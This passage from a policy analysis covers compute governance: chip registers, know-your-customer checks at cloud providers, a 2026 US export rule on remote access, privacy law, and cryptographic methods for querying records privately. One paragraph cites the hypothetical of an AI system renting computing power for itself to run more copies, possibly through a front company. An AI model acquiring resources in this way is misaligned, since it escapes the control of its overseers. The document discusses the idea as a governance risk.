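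Shavit's goal requires many more checks than Fist and Grunewald's. He estimated that a 90% chance of catching one large training run anywhere in the world within 30 days of its completion would require about 232,000 checks a year among 10 million chips. Under his assumptions, such a run could be done in 30 days on only about 1,300 chips, or 0.013% of the total. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

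### Feasibility and objections

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates a register of owners and locations as highly feasible and estimates that it would take less than a year. That is plausible for a database of what large owners declare, but keeping it accurate through every resale could take much longer. For comparison, the law on tracking drug packages dates from 2013, and small pharmacies are still exempt. Chips would be easier to track in one respect, because far fewer companies sell them.

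Convergence Analysis distinguished between registering chips at manufacture and reporting their later sales. Registering chips at manufacture would need the cooperation of only two or three American vendors, since Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market in 2024. To track later sales, the United States would have to demand reports on sales between foreign companies and greatly expand its export rules to enforce that demand. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object.

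BIS has since gone part of the way with its monthly reports, which some foreign companies may also have to file.

Chips that have already been sold are a harder problem. By 2023, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and Shavit acknowledged that governments might not be able to find some of them. He replied that old chips would gradually matter less as new ones improved. That is still true, but sales have grown so much since 2023 that a register begun now would start with a far larger backlog of unrecorded chips. Governments could require owners to declare the chips they already have, but owners with a lot to hide would be the least likely to comply.

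*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers developers who try to evade a register by spreading a training run over many sites. This is less efficient than using one large site, so developers need more chips in total, which makes it harder to evade a register that covers most chips. But developers are getting better at combining different kinds of hardware, so a company could add old, unregistered chips to its registered ones and exceed a legal limit without the regulator noticing.

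A register raises privacy concerns for small buyers. Sastry and colleagues ask how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse it, and whether it could leave out small consumers. The usual response is to cover only specialised chips and large purchases. By Jones's figures, a register of high-end data-centre chips would leave out 99.99974% of all semiconductor chips. Governments also already collect comparable information, such as the reports American businesses must file on cash payments of more than $10,000.

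CNAS's 2023 plan could exempt purchases of eight or fewer chips from inspection, as long as such purchases remained a small part of the market. A smuggler could exploit this exemption to get 10,000 chips through 1,250 purchases. That would be slow and involve many people, but sellers would still have to watch for related buyers.

Some chipmakers might refuse to take part. Supporters of a register say that advanced factories are few and hard to build in secret, and that governments could detect new ones by tracking sales of the machines that print circuits onto wafers. But a country could still make chips openly and decline to register them. Huawei, for instance, gets AI chips from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, according to CNAS's 2025 paper. A register meant to stop the smuggling of American chips could leave out SMIC's chips, but an international agreement on training large models would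 have to cover them, so it would need China's participation.

Cost is a weaker objection to a register limited to exports. Fist and Grunewald estimate that their full programme would cost about $10.9 million a year with 500 inspections and $11.8 million with 5,000. The difference is small because most of the money would pay for 33 staff, whom BIS would need in either case. The higher figure is about 6% of BIS's $191 million budget in 2025. A pilot that used existing inspectors could cost less than $1 million.

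Chip owners would bear some of the burden too. Fist and Grunewald argue that it would be small because data centres already replace faulty chips. They estimate that about 100 in every 2,000 chips fail each year, whereas BIS would ask for only one in 2,000. But their plan dates from 2023, and a chip in a 72-chip rack may be harder to remove and post than one in an ordinary server. On-site checks would avoid that difficulty but would need more inspectors or more travel.

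*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, by Grunewald and co-authors, suggests requiring importers to hire private auditors, accredited by BIS, to inspect their sites for diversion. This would shift much of the cost away from the government, but the companies being inspected would pay the auditors, which could encourage the kind of "friendly" audit alleged in the New York case. BIS could reduce that risk by choosing the auditor itself and billing the importer.

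## Customer records at companies that rent out computing power

The company that owns an AI chip is often not the one training a model on it. A developer can rent thousands of chips for a few months, and a register of owners would list only the company that rents them out. To find the developer, a regulator needs the customer records of compute providers. US officials and legislators have tried several ways of requiring these records since 2023. Of the attempts described here, only an export rule covering data centres outside the United States is in force as of December 2026.

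### What a provider already knows

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) write in *Governing Through the Cloud* that developers rent computing power because large data centres are expensive to build and cheaper to run at scale. Even leading developers have depended on other companies' machines. OpenAI partnered with Microsoft, and Anthropic partnered with Amazon and Google.

Several companies can stand between the chip and the model. One may own the building, while another owns the servers and leases them to a cloud company. The cloud company sells computing time to a developer, which may be training the model for somebody else. The building's owner may know little more than how much electricity its tenant uses.

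The company that sells the computing time knows much more. Its contract names the customer, and its payment records show which bank or card the money came from. Its usage records show how many chips of each type the customer used, and for how long. It probably also logs the internet addresses the customer connects from. Heim and colleagues note that providers collect such data to bill customers, market and improve their service, and meet legal duties.

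But a provider has little commercial reason to find out who owns a paying customer or what the customer's model is for. A know-your-customer (KYC) check adds this information.

Some developers own their chips, so there is no rental contract to inspect. Heim and colleagues would treat these developers as compute providers too, so that they couldn't escape the rules by describing their training as internal use.

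### A customer check based on the bill

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require compute providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on large customers. Banks developed these checks, and Microsoft had already suggested using them for AI. At the time, American cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips.

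The scheme would apply to customers whose total number of operations exceeds a threshold. Providers can calculate this total from the chip-hours on their bills. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour. A customer billed for 28 million chip-hours, equivalent to roughly 13,000 chips running for 90 days, could therefore have performed up to about 10^26 operations.

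The result is an upper limit, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they ran at 40% of their top speed, the customer would have performed about 4 × 10^25 operations. The provider can calculate the upper limit from the invoice, but it needs technical data on how busy the chips were to correct for the time they spent waiting.

Providers would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, look for fraud and keep records. They would report a customer to the government only if it matched a government profile of "high-risk" customers, so most customers' names would stay with the provider. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and revise the threshold as developers learned to train models with less computing power.

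A customer could avoid the threshold by dividing its work among several providers, so Egan and Heim wanted providers to cooperate with each other and with the government. Rivals that share customer information may break competition law, so the paper recommends official guidance on what they may share. The DEA's opioid tool solved a similar problem by having the government add up the figures.

Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting chips to Chinese companies. They thought it would take business from American companies and push China to develop its own alternatives. They also argued that a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while a government can't recall a chip after export. This is an advantage, but the provider can't take back a model the customer has already trained and downloaded.

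Egan and Heim raise the possibility of an AI system trying to rent computing power for itself, for example to run more copies. The scheme might also catch this, because a provider that verified each large customer as a genuine legal entity would have a chance to refuse the system. The check would be less effective if the system had persuaded or paid a real company to open the account.

### Judging the work without reading it

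A large bill doesn't show whether the customer trained a new model, answered millions of users' questions with an old one, or simulated the weather. Heim and colleagues argue that providers could probably distinguish some kinds of work using data they already have, without reading the customer's code or files.

A provider could plausibly use its measurements of chip activity, network traffic and power to tell whether a customer is training a large model or serving users. Training usually keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. Chips that serve users work mostly in smaller groups, and their activity rises and falls with the time of day.

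The patterns of training and serving users are becoming harder to tell apart. In some training, a model now attempts many problems and learns from the results, and generating those attempts resembles serving users. A customer could also disguise a training run by adding pointless work or slowing parts of it down. Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion among the problems that still need research.

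Providers also can't see everything a regulator might want to know. Heim and colleagues write that a provider could not check what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. They suggest that "confidential computing", which uses protected hardware to process data that the provider can't read, might eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing the rest of their code and data.

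Usage records are most reliable for measuring how much computing power a customer used. A provider needs an accurate count of chip-hours to get paid, and a customer can use its own records to dispute that count. To classify the work, the provider would have to infer what the chips were doing, so mistakes would be more likely. A sensible provider would use the classification to decide which customers to question.

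### Three attempts to require customer records

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models and large computing clusters. It also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and to make sure that their foreign resellers checked customers' identities. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order defined such models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations on a large cluster.

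The two parts had different legal bases. The reports from developers and cluster owners were based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence. If a company asks for confidentiality, officials may not publish what they obtain under the Act's information-gathering section unless the president finds that secrecy would harm the national defence. The cloud rules were based on emergency economic powers, so this protection would not automatically have applied. A cloud company would probably have had to rely on the Freedom of Information Act's general exemption for confidential business information.

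In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. In practice, providers would have had to ask every customer for enough information to determine who was foreign. The department could have exempted providers that ran a good programme for preventing abuse of their services.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 later that year. The bill covered domestic and foreign customers, but only those using enough computing power to train a model above its threshold, again 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million.

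| | Executive order (2023) | Proposed federal rule (2024) | SB 1047 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Foreign | Foreign | Anyone using enough computing to train a covered model |
| Main fields | Identity, address, payment details, contact details, internet addresses | The same, plus details of any reportable training run | Identity, payment details, contact details, business purpose, internet addresses |
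| Retention | Left to Commerce | Two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it | Seven years |
| Trigger for a report | A foreign customer trains a large model that could aid cyberattacks | The same, usually with 15 days to report | A request from the state attorney general |
| Recipient | Commerce | Commerce | California's attorney general |
| Status | Revoked in January 2025 | Apparently never made final | Vetoed in September 2024 |

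Under the California bill, providers would have kept the records until an official asked for them, so the attorney general would first have needed some reason to ask. The bill would also have required cluster operators to be able to shut down a customer's models quickly. Under the federal proposal, Commerce would have received the details of a training run without requesting them, so it could have discovered a developer it had never heard of.

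The federal proposal would have required providers to keep a foreign customer's identity records for two years after the account closed. If a customer closed its account in March 2025 and officials connected it with an attack in April 2027, the provider could already have deleted the records. California's seven-year period would have left investigators plenty of time, but would also have given hackers longer to steal payment details.

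President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on foreign training runs. The proposal's identity checks also drew on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so Commerce could have finished that part of the rule, but it appears not to have done so.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, saying that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence. He didn't single out the customer checks. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which regulates developers of the most advanced models but does not include SB 1047's requirements for cluster operators.

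Heim and colleagues wanted the federal government to extend its scheme to large domestic customers. The government has instead moved towards controlling foreign data centres through the companies that supply them.

### The limit of 12 million TPP

Section 744.24 of BIS's November 2026 rule deals with remote access. It requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips if the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, such as China, Russia or Iran. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

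One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit, according to National Law Review. For Nvidia's newer B200, 334 chips exceed it, as do five racks of 72 chips each. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. That figure measured shipments, while the new limit applies to how much computing power the restricted companies can use at once.

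TPP measures speed, whereas the thresholds in the 2023 order and SB 1047 counted total operations. A company renting 757 H100s would be just under the new limit. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, the company would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. Section 744.24 therefore applies to far smaller customers than the earlier thresholds were designed to cover.

The limit applies to the combined use of all the data centre's restricted customers. Suppose three Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in the same building. None is close to the limit on its own, but together they use 14.2 million TPP, so the supplier needs a licence.

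BIS also adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. The links may be purely digital, so two buildings in different countries can count as one data center. An operator with several sites may therefore want to separate the machines its restricted customers use from the rest.

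The rule also covers indirect use. If a data centre's Singaporean customer trains models for a Chinese company, that computing can count towards the limit, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The data centre would have to ask about its customer's clients, but its existing contracts may not entitle it to an answer, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

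Computing used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop, is exempt if the system doesn't generate new content and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. This exemption depends on knowing what the customer's chips are doing. Usage records might show that a customer is training a model, but probably wouldn't reliably show whether it was a recommender or a chatbot. Without access to the code, the provider may have to rely on what the customer says.

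Section 744.24 doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. The gap that Egan and Heim described in 2023 therefore seems largely to remain for those data centres. American providers must still avoid doing business with people and companies under US sanctions, so they have some reason to screen their customers' names.

### Records that suppliers should collect

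BIS expects a supplier to obtain information about the foreign data centre's KYC checks and to be able to produce it. The information should show whether anyone in Macau or an arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knows about a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale.

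The chip seller has to ask at the time of the sale who its customer's customers are, but those tenants can change later. If the sale needs no licence, the seller must warn the data centre that it will need one if it later exceeds the limit, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The data centre is then responsible for applying. BIS treats such a change of use as a transfer of the chips within the country, even though nobody has moved them. Data centres owned by American companies are not exempt, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

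Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Under the rule, those that don't could "face future export restrictions".

A data centre that gives its supplier KYC information about its customers depends mainly on its contract with the supplier to keep that information confidential. A server maker that also sells to competing data centres could learn which companies rent the most computing power and approach them. The Export Control Reform Act should protect the information once BIS collects it.

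The rule requires "sufficient information" about the checks, so a data centre may not need to hand over its whole customer list. It could instead describe its checking procedure and certify the total TPP its restricted customers use, which an independent auditor could confirm. BIS would have to say whether it accepts this. Until it does, suppliers will probably ask for more information than they need.

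Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three largest banks have also begun asking data-centre clients in South-East Asia who uses their chips, and want proof that they comply with the new rule. Bloomberg reported this, and The Insider relayed it in Russian in *Крупные банки начали проверять дата-центры в Юго-Восточной Азии из-за новых ограничений США*. Lenders froze preparations for a $480 million loan that would have paid for Nvidia chips for ByteDance. Data centres may find it harder to refuse such questions from their bank than from a supplier.

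BIS needs this outside help because it has little direct power over a provider in Malaysia or Singapore. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his country does not enforce American export controls but doesn't want companies to use Singapore to get around them. BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter limits on chip exports for countries that tolerate evasion.

### One customer at two providers

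Johor Compute's 512 chips have a TPP of 16,000 each, or 8.2 million in total, so the company could rent all of them to Chinese companies without reaching the limit in section 744.24. But BIS's older test, of whether a restricted company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, would still apply, and it matters more than the new one for a data centre this small.

Suppose Lanting Models, an invented company headquartered in Shanghai, rents 250 chips from Johor Compute and 600 from Batam Cloud, an invented Indonesian provider with 2,000 chips of the same type. The two providers have different owners and no network connection between them, and neither has any other restricted customer.

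| | Johor Compute | Batam Cloud | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the data centre | 512 | 2,000 | 2,512 |
| Chips rented to Lanting | 250 | 600 | 850 |
| Lanting's TPP | 4.0 million | 9.6 million | 13.6 million |
| Lanting's share of the data centre | 49% | 30% | 34% |
| Above 12 million TPP? | No | No | Yes |

Lanting has more than 12 million TPP in total, but neither provider exceeds the limit or the 50% threshold. Both can answer their suppliers' questions truthfully. Johor Compute's supplier sees a Chinese customer using 4.0 million TPP, and Batam Cloud's supplier sees one using 9.6 million. Nobody adds the two figures together unless the providers share a supplier that compares their answers.

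The arrangement might stop being lawful if Lanting used both sets of chips for one training run. Its software would then be sharing work between the two sites, and BIS could argue that Lanting had linked them. But the definition seems to have been written with operators' networks in mind, and it is unclear whether a customer's connection counts. The providers might not notice the connection, because they would see encrypted traffic leaving the building, which is normal.

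If Lanting kept the two jobs separate, it would gain less from splitting its order, because it could train two smaller models at once but could not easily combine the chips to train a larger one. The loophole is therefore more useful to a company that needs a lot of computing for many tasks than to one that wants to train the largest possible model.

To close it, BIS could count each customer's use across all providers. Someone would then have to collect the figures, or the providers would have to calculate a joint total without showing each other their records. BIS would also need to know that "Lanting Models" in Malaysia and, say, "LM Research" in Indonesia had the same parent company.

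### Whether BIS may regulate rentals

Lawyers dispute whether BIS has the power to restrict computing services. The Export Control Reform Act lets it control exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, but a customer who rents time on a chip receives none of the hardware. BIS used to advise that a service providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider was not sending the user any goods, software or technology.

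BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote use through the cloud. WilmerHale points out that this support apparently rested on the view that BIS needed a new statute. The bill has some support from both parties but has not become law. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

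BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". The agency's best argument is that it is still regulating hardware. American chips remain subject to the export regulations after they leave the United States, and BIS has long restricted how foreign buyers may use controlled goods. On this view, telling a Malaysian company not to use its chips for a Chinese military contractor is much like telling it not to use an American machine tool to make missile parts.

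That argument works well for the duty on suppliers, because they are exporting something, but it is weaker for a data centre that bought its chips years ago and has just signed a new customer. BIS has to describe the new rental contract as a transfer of the chips, although the same company still owns and operates them. WilmerHale also note that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

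Challenging BIS in court would be difficult. The Act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual statute on judicial review of federal agencies, so a company would probably have to argue that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers or violated the Constitution. Many companies would rather comply than risk losing access to American chips during a court case.

The rule also has an unusual origin. BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed its drafting and wrote it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. This administration or a later one could weaken it without a court decision.

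### How banks answer a name search

American banks offer a model for searching many companies' records without collecting them in one place. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, investigators can ask whether any bank has dealt with a particular suspect. The process works as follows:

1. An investigator certifies that there is credible evidence linking a named person or company to money laundering or terrorism.
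2. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) reviews the request and sends the name to thousands of financial institutions, usually in a batch every two weeks.
3. Each institution searches for current accounts, accounts from the past 12 months and certain transactions from the past six months.
4. An institution with a match has two weeks to tell FinCEN. One without a match doesn't reply.
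5. The investigator uses a subpoena or other legal process to obtain the actual records from the institutions that matched.

Banks search their own customer lists for a suspect's name and tell the government only that a match exists, without handing over the lists. They may not tell the suspect about the search or use the name for most other purposes.

A similar search of computing providers could start with a suspect model or cyberattack. Suppose BIS had evidence that Lanting Models was breaking export rules and sent that name to 40 providers. Only Johor Compute and Batam Cloud would reply. BIS could then demand their usage records and discover the total of 13.6 million TPP. The other 38 providers would reveal only that they had no such customer.

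The search depends on the quality of the records. US banks must identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a company that opens an account, plus one person who controls the company, as Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) explains. If compute providers recorded owners the same way, BIS could search for Lanting's parent and find accounts in a subsidiary's name. The search would still miss a front company whose real owner had used a friend's name.

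In November 2026, FinCEN proposed letting banks obtain ownership details from third parties if the customer certifies that the details are accurate. Compute providers could benefit from the same arrangement, since one company may rent from several of them, but one wrong entry could then appear in every provider's records.

Section 314(a) is much worse at hiding the query, because thousands of institutions learn the suspect's name, although it is illegal for them to pass it on. A search of 40 compute providers would reveal the name to fewer companies, but some of them might compete with the suspect or have invested in it. The government could limit this exposure by searching only when it had serious evidence, and by asking only providers with a significant number of chips.

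A name search also works only if the searcher already knows which customer to look for. Exposing Lanting in the first place would take a search for any customer that has rented more than 12 million TPP in total. For that, providers would have to report their large customers or take part in a joint calculation.

### Privacy and constitutional limits

Companies can't simply volunteer customer records to the US government. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts disclosure by services that offer computer storage or processing to the public, a description that seems to fit most companies renting out AI chips. The Act has exceptions, including for emergencies, but the government usually needs legal process. The type of process depends on the data:

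| Provider's data | Likely legal category | What investigators usually need |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, address, payment method and length of service | Basic subscriber information | A subpoena |
| Detailed measurements of chip activity and network traffic | Other customer records | A court order based on specific facts |
| Code, training data and the model itself | Contents | A search warrant |

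Monthly chip-hours are hard to classify. They resemble the type and length of service, which the subscriber category includes, but Congress wrote the law long before anyone trained a large model on rented chips. A regulator that wanted regular reports would be safest with a new statute listing exactly what providers must disclose. A version of section 314(a) for computing would also need its own law, because even a one-word reply to a name search reveals that somebody is a customer.

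The Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, sets a further limit, though the Supreme Court has generally allowed the government to require business records. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), it upheld the law requiring banks to keep certain records and report large transactions. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), it held that a customer had no protected interest in a bank's records of his account. By analogy, a compute provider's bills should be fairly easy to obtain.

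A later decision, *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), complicates the analogy. The court required a warrant for a week or more of a person's mobile-phone location records, even though the phone company held them, because they revealed so much about his life. A developer could argue that detailed measurements of its chips reveal its research too. But *Carpenter* concerned an individual's movements, and the court called its decision narrow. Companies have weaker privacy claims, particularly over how much of a service they bought.

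Providers also have rights. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before being punished for refusing. The court left in place the requirement to keep the registers. Regulators could therefore require providers to record their large customers, but should let a provider challenge a demand for those records before fining it for refusing.

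Regulators can reduce these risks by setting the threshold so high that it affects companies spending millions of dollars and almost never an individual. They can also collect identities and totals routinely, but ask for technical measurements only with a court order. Providers can mention the reports in their contracts, so that customers know about them before they rent.

Another option is to cover only foreign customers, as the federal proposals did. Foreign companies operating abroad generally can't claim American constitutional rights. But a provider would still have to question its American customers to find out which customers are foreign, and a domestic developer can build a dangerous model as easily as a foreign one.

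Foreign providers have to follow their own countries' laws. A data centre in Germany that answers an American supplier's questions may be passing on names and contact details of its customers' staff, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects. Company names and TPP totals are mostly outside that law, so the data centre could probably leave out individuals and still give the supplier most of what BIS expects. This would be harder if a customer were owned by an individual.

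Monitoring the type of work is the hardest practice to defend. Providers need to count chip-hours anyway, but if a government required them to measure chip activity constantly, they would be watching their customers on its behalf, and courts could treat that as a government search. Customers might also move to providers in countries without such a requirement, which is one reason Heim and colleagues think oversight through compute providers will need international agreement to last.

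## Answering queries without revealing the records

Companies resist reporting their customers partly because whoever receives the list can read all of it. An investigator usually needs only one entry, and cryptographic methods can reveal that entry, or just a yes-or-no answer, while keeping the rest secret.

Two invented tasks show how queries can be answered without revealing the records. In the first, BIS wants to know who last bought the P1 chip that police found in Shenzhen. In the second, Kijang Data, a Malaysian company, has bought 400 P1 chips from Pecan Components, 350 from Hickory and 380 from Walnut. A regulator wants to know whether Kijang has bought more than 1,000 in total, but the three distributors don't want to show each other their sales.

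### Splitting the list between two offices

Some of the protection needs no cryptography. One office could hold the serial numbers, each paired with a random code, while a second office holds the list that matches codes to buyers' names. A thief who copied the first office's list would have only serial numbers and meaningless codes.

To trace the Shenzhen chip, an investigator would give the first office the serial number and a legal ground, such as an open case in which police have recovered the chip. If the office approves, it releases the code. The second office then decides separately whether to release the name. Both offices log who asked, when, on what ground and what they received. Someone outside the two offices has to read the logs, or they will deter very little misuse. The logs also need protection, because they show which companies are under suspicion.

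If each buyer, such as Kijang, has one code for all its purchases, the first office can count the chips beside each code and probably guess who the largest buyers are. A new code for every sale prevents this, but then the first office can't add up what Kijang has bought. Split custody therefore works better for tracing a chip to its last buyer than for totaling a buyer's purchases.

*Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) discusses a similar choice for a system that keeps signatures secret until agreed conditions are met. A system with a single custodian, such as a law firm or regulator, is easier to run, but dividing the work limits what any one party can learn or do. In the divided version, a registrar checks who may take part, and a separate service collects the encrypted submissions. The service uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without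 revealing the facts behind it. A chip register could use such a proof to check that a seller's encrypted entry names a buyer with a verified account, without learning which buyer.

### Hashed serial numbers

A simpler idea is to replace each serial number or name with its hash. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string that looks random, and nobody can run it backwards. The same text always gives the same string, so two companies can compare hashes to find matches.

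But anyone can hash guesses and look for matches in a stolen list. If P1 serial numbers have ten digits, there are 10 billion possibilities, and a computer that makes a billion guesses a second can hash them all in 10 seconds. Buyers' names are even easier to recover, because an attacker can take guesses from official company registers.

The US Federal Trade Commission's *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024) warns companies that hashes can still be used to identify people, even though a hashed telephone number looks meaningless.

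Longer identifiers would make ch ­numbers harder to guess. If each chip carried a random 128-bit number, trying every possibility at the same speed would take about 10^22 years. This would not protect the identifiers of chips already sold or the names of buyers.

Mixing a secret key into the hash keeps outsiders from guessing what was hashed. But Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) explain in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* that both parties to the comparison need the key, so each can still decode the other's list. Their system, SecureDNA, checks orders for custom-made DNA against a database of dangerous sequences. Customers' orders are trade secrets, and the database could help somebody make a weapon, so neither side can show its data to the other. SecureDNA therefore gives the key to a third party that never sees the data.

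### Matching with a key nobody else holds

A chip register could work the same way. Sellers would first use the key server to build an index of masked serial numbers, each with an encrypted pointer to the seller that holds the record. A search for the Shenzhen chip would then take four steps:

1. The investigator hashes the serial number and scrambles the result with a random number, which is called blinding.
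2. The key server applies its secret key to the blinded number and returns it.
3. The investigator removes the blinding, leaving the masked serial number.
4. The database looks for that masked number in its index and returns the pointer.

A toy example shows why the investigator can remove the blinding after the key server has applied its secret. The example keeps only the remainder after dividing each result by 23. Suppose the serial number hashes to 4 and the investigator picks 3 as the random number. The investigator computes 4^3 = 64 and sends the remainder, 18. The key server's secret is 5, so it computes 18^5 and returns the remainder, 3.

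To cancel the blinding, the investigator raises the reply, 3, to the power of 4. This works because the powers repeat every 11 steps, and the blinding exponent, 3, times 4 is 12, one more than 11. Dividing 3^4 = 81 by 23 leaves 12. Applying the secret directly gives the same answer, because 4^5 = 1,024 also leaves 12. The key server saw only 18, which could have come from any serial number. Real systems use far larger numbers so that nobody can find the secret by trial and error.

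The key server can also limit the number of requests. At 100 a day, trying 10 billion serial numbers would take about 270,000 years.

A single key server would be an obvious target, and the system would stop working if that server failed. SecureDNA splits the key into shares held by several servers. In Baum and colleagues' example, any three of five servers can do the calculation, so two can be offline. The servers replace their shares regularly, perhaps every two weeks, so an attacker has to break into three of them between replacements to get the key.

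### Comparing two lists

The trace starts with one serial number, but sometimes an agency instead has a list of suspects and wants to know whether any are customers of a particular company. Private set intersection is a family of methods for finding the entries that two lists share without revealing the others.

Suppose BIS has 20 suspects and a compute provider has 3,000 customers. Each side masks names with its own secret key. BIS masks its 20 names and sends them to the provider, which adds its own mask and returns them in the same order. The provider also masks its 3,000 names, shuffles them and sends them to BIS, which adds its mask. Every name now has both masks, and the order of masking doesn't affect the result, so a name on both lists gives the same number. If BIS's seventh entry has a match, BIS knows that its seventh suspect is a customer.

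The provider learns that BIS asked about 20 names but not which ones, whereas banks in a section 314(a) search learn the names. BIS learns how many customers the provider has, unless the provider adds fake entries.

The provider also has to trust that BIS submitted 20 real suspects and not names an official picked arbitrarily. A court could approve the list beforehand and sign each masked entry. *Labeled* versions of the method return extra information with each match, which could be the quantity bought. *Labeled Delegated PSI and its Applications in the Public Sector* (2025) covers their use by governments.

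### An encrypted gun register

The closest design to a private search for the last purchaser is a gun registry. The office of US Senator Ron Wyden was drafting a bill for a voluntary national registry in which each county would control its own encrypted records. In *A Decentralized and Encrypted National Gun Registry*, Kamara, Moataz and colleagues designed a system to meet the bill's requirements and built a prototype.

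An encrypted central directory lists each gun's serial number with the county that registered the gun. Two custodians each hold part of the key. An investigator splits the serial number into two random-looking pieces and sends one to each custodian. The custodians jointly calculate a search code without either seeing the serial number, and a server uses the code to find the entry. Only the investigator can read the county's name.

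Next, the investigator contacts the county official who holds the key to the local records. Their computers run another joint calculation, which gives the investigator the matching record. The official knows that someone has searched but not what they searched for. If the official is offline, any two of three backups can stand in.

For chips, the directory could point to the seller instead of the county. BIS could then trace the Shenzhen chip through Pecan's records without telling Pecan which chip or customer it was interested in, so nobody at Pecan could warn the customer.

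In tests with 400 million records, the prototype took 300 milliseconds to find the county and at most a minute to search the largest county's 50 million records for 100 matches. Adding 10,000 records took 45 minutes. At that rate, adding a million chips would take about 75 hours, which is slow but manageable.

An official who can't see the query can't judge whether the search is justified. Kamara and colleagues let the official refuse to decrypt a result with too many records. That would stop an investigator from browsing but not from making an unjustified search for one person, so another body would have to approve the search first.

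A county can leave the system by destroying its key, if its backups do the same. An international chip register with this feature might attract governments that would otherwise stay out, but it would also let a government leave just as an investigation was getting close.

The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, objected to the idea in *Hi-Tech Licensing and Registration is Still Just Licensing and Registration* (2021). Encryption changes who can read a register, but it doesn't answer people who object to being on one at all. The objection matters less for chip sellers, which have to keep sales records anyway.

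### Adding up sales without sharing them

The second task, finding out whether Kijang has bought more than 1,000 chips, requires secret sharing. Each distributor splits its figure into three numbers and sends one to each of three servers run by different organisations. The first two numbers are random, and the distributor chooses the third so that the last four digits of the sum equal its true figure.

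| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Last four digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pecan | 7,215 | 1,904 | 1,281 | 0400 |
| Hickory | 2,648 | 5,533 | 2,169 | 0350 |
| Walnut | 4,907 | 8,012 | 7,461 | 0380 |
| Server's total (last four digits) | 4,770 | 5,449 | 0911 | 1130 |

Server 1 sees 7,215, 2,648 and 4,907, which reveal nothing about the sales. Each server adds up its own column. If the servers then publish their totals, anyone can add them and learn that Kijang has bought 1,130 chips.

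Publishing the total has the same weakness as the DEA's lookup tool for opioid distributors, because Pecan can subtract its own 400 and learn that its rivals sold 730 between them. If Pecan and Hickory share their sales figures, they can work out that Walnut sold 380.

The servers can instead keep their totals secret and jointly calculate only whether the sum exceeds 1,000. One way is to convert the hidden sum into hidden binary digits and compare them with the limit's digits, starting from the left. In binary, 1,130 is 10001101010 and 1,000 is 01111101000, so the first digit shows that the sum is larger. The servers do this without seeing the sum's digits and publish only the answer, "yes". Pecan then learns that its rivals together sold more than 600 chips. If Pecan and Hickory combine their figures, they learn that Walnut sold more than 250.

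The same calculation could show BIS that Lanting Models was using more than 12 million TPP across its two providers.

All of these arrangements fail if the wrong parties work together:

| Method | Who must not collude | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Split list | The two offices | Every buyer and chip |
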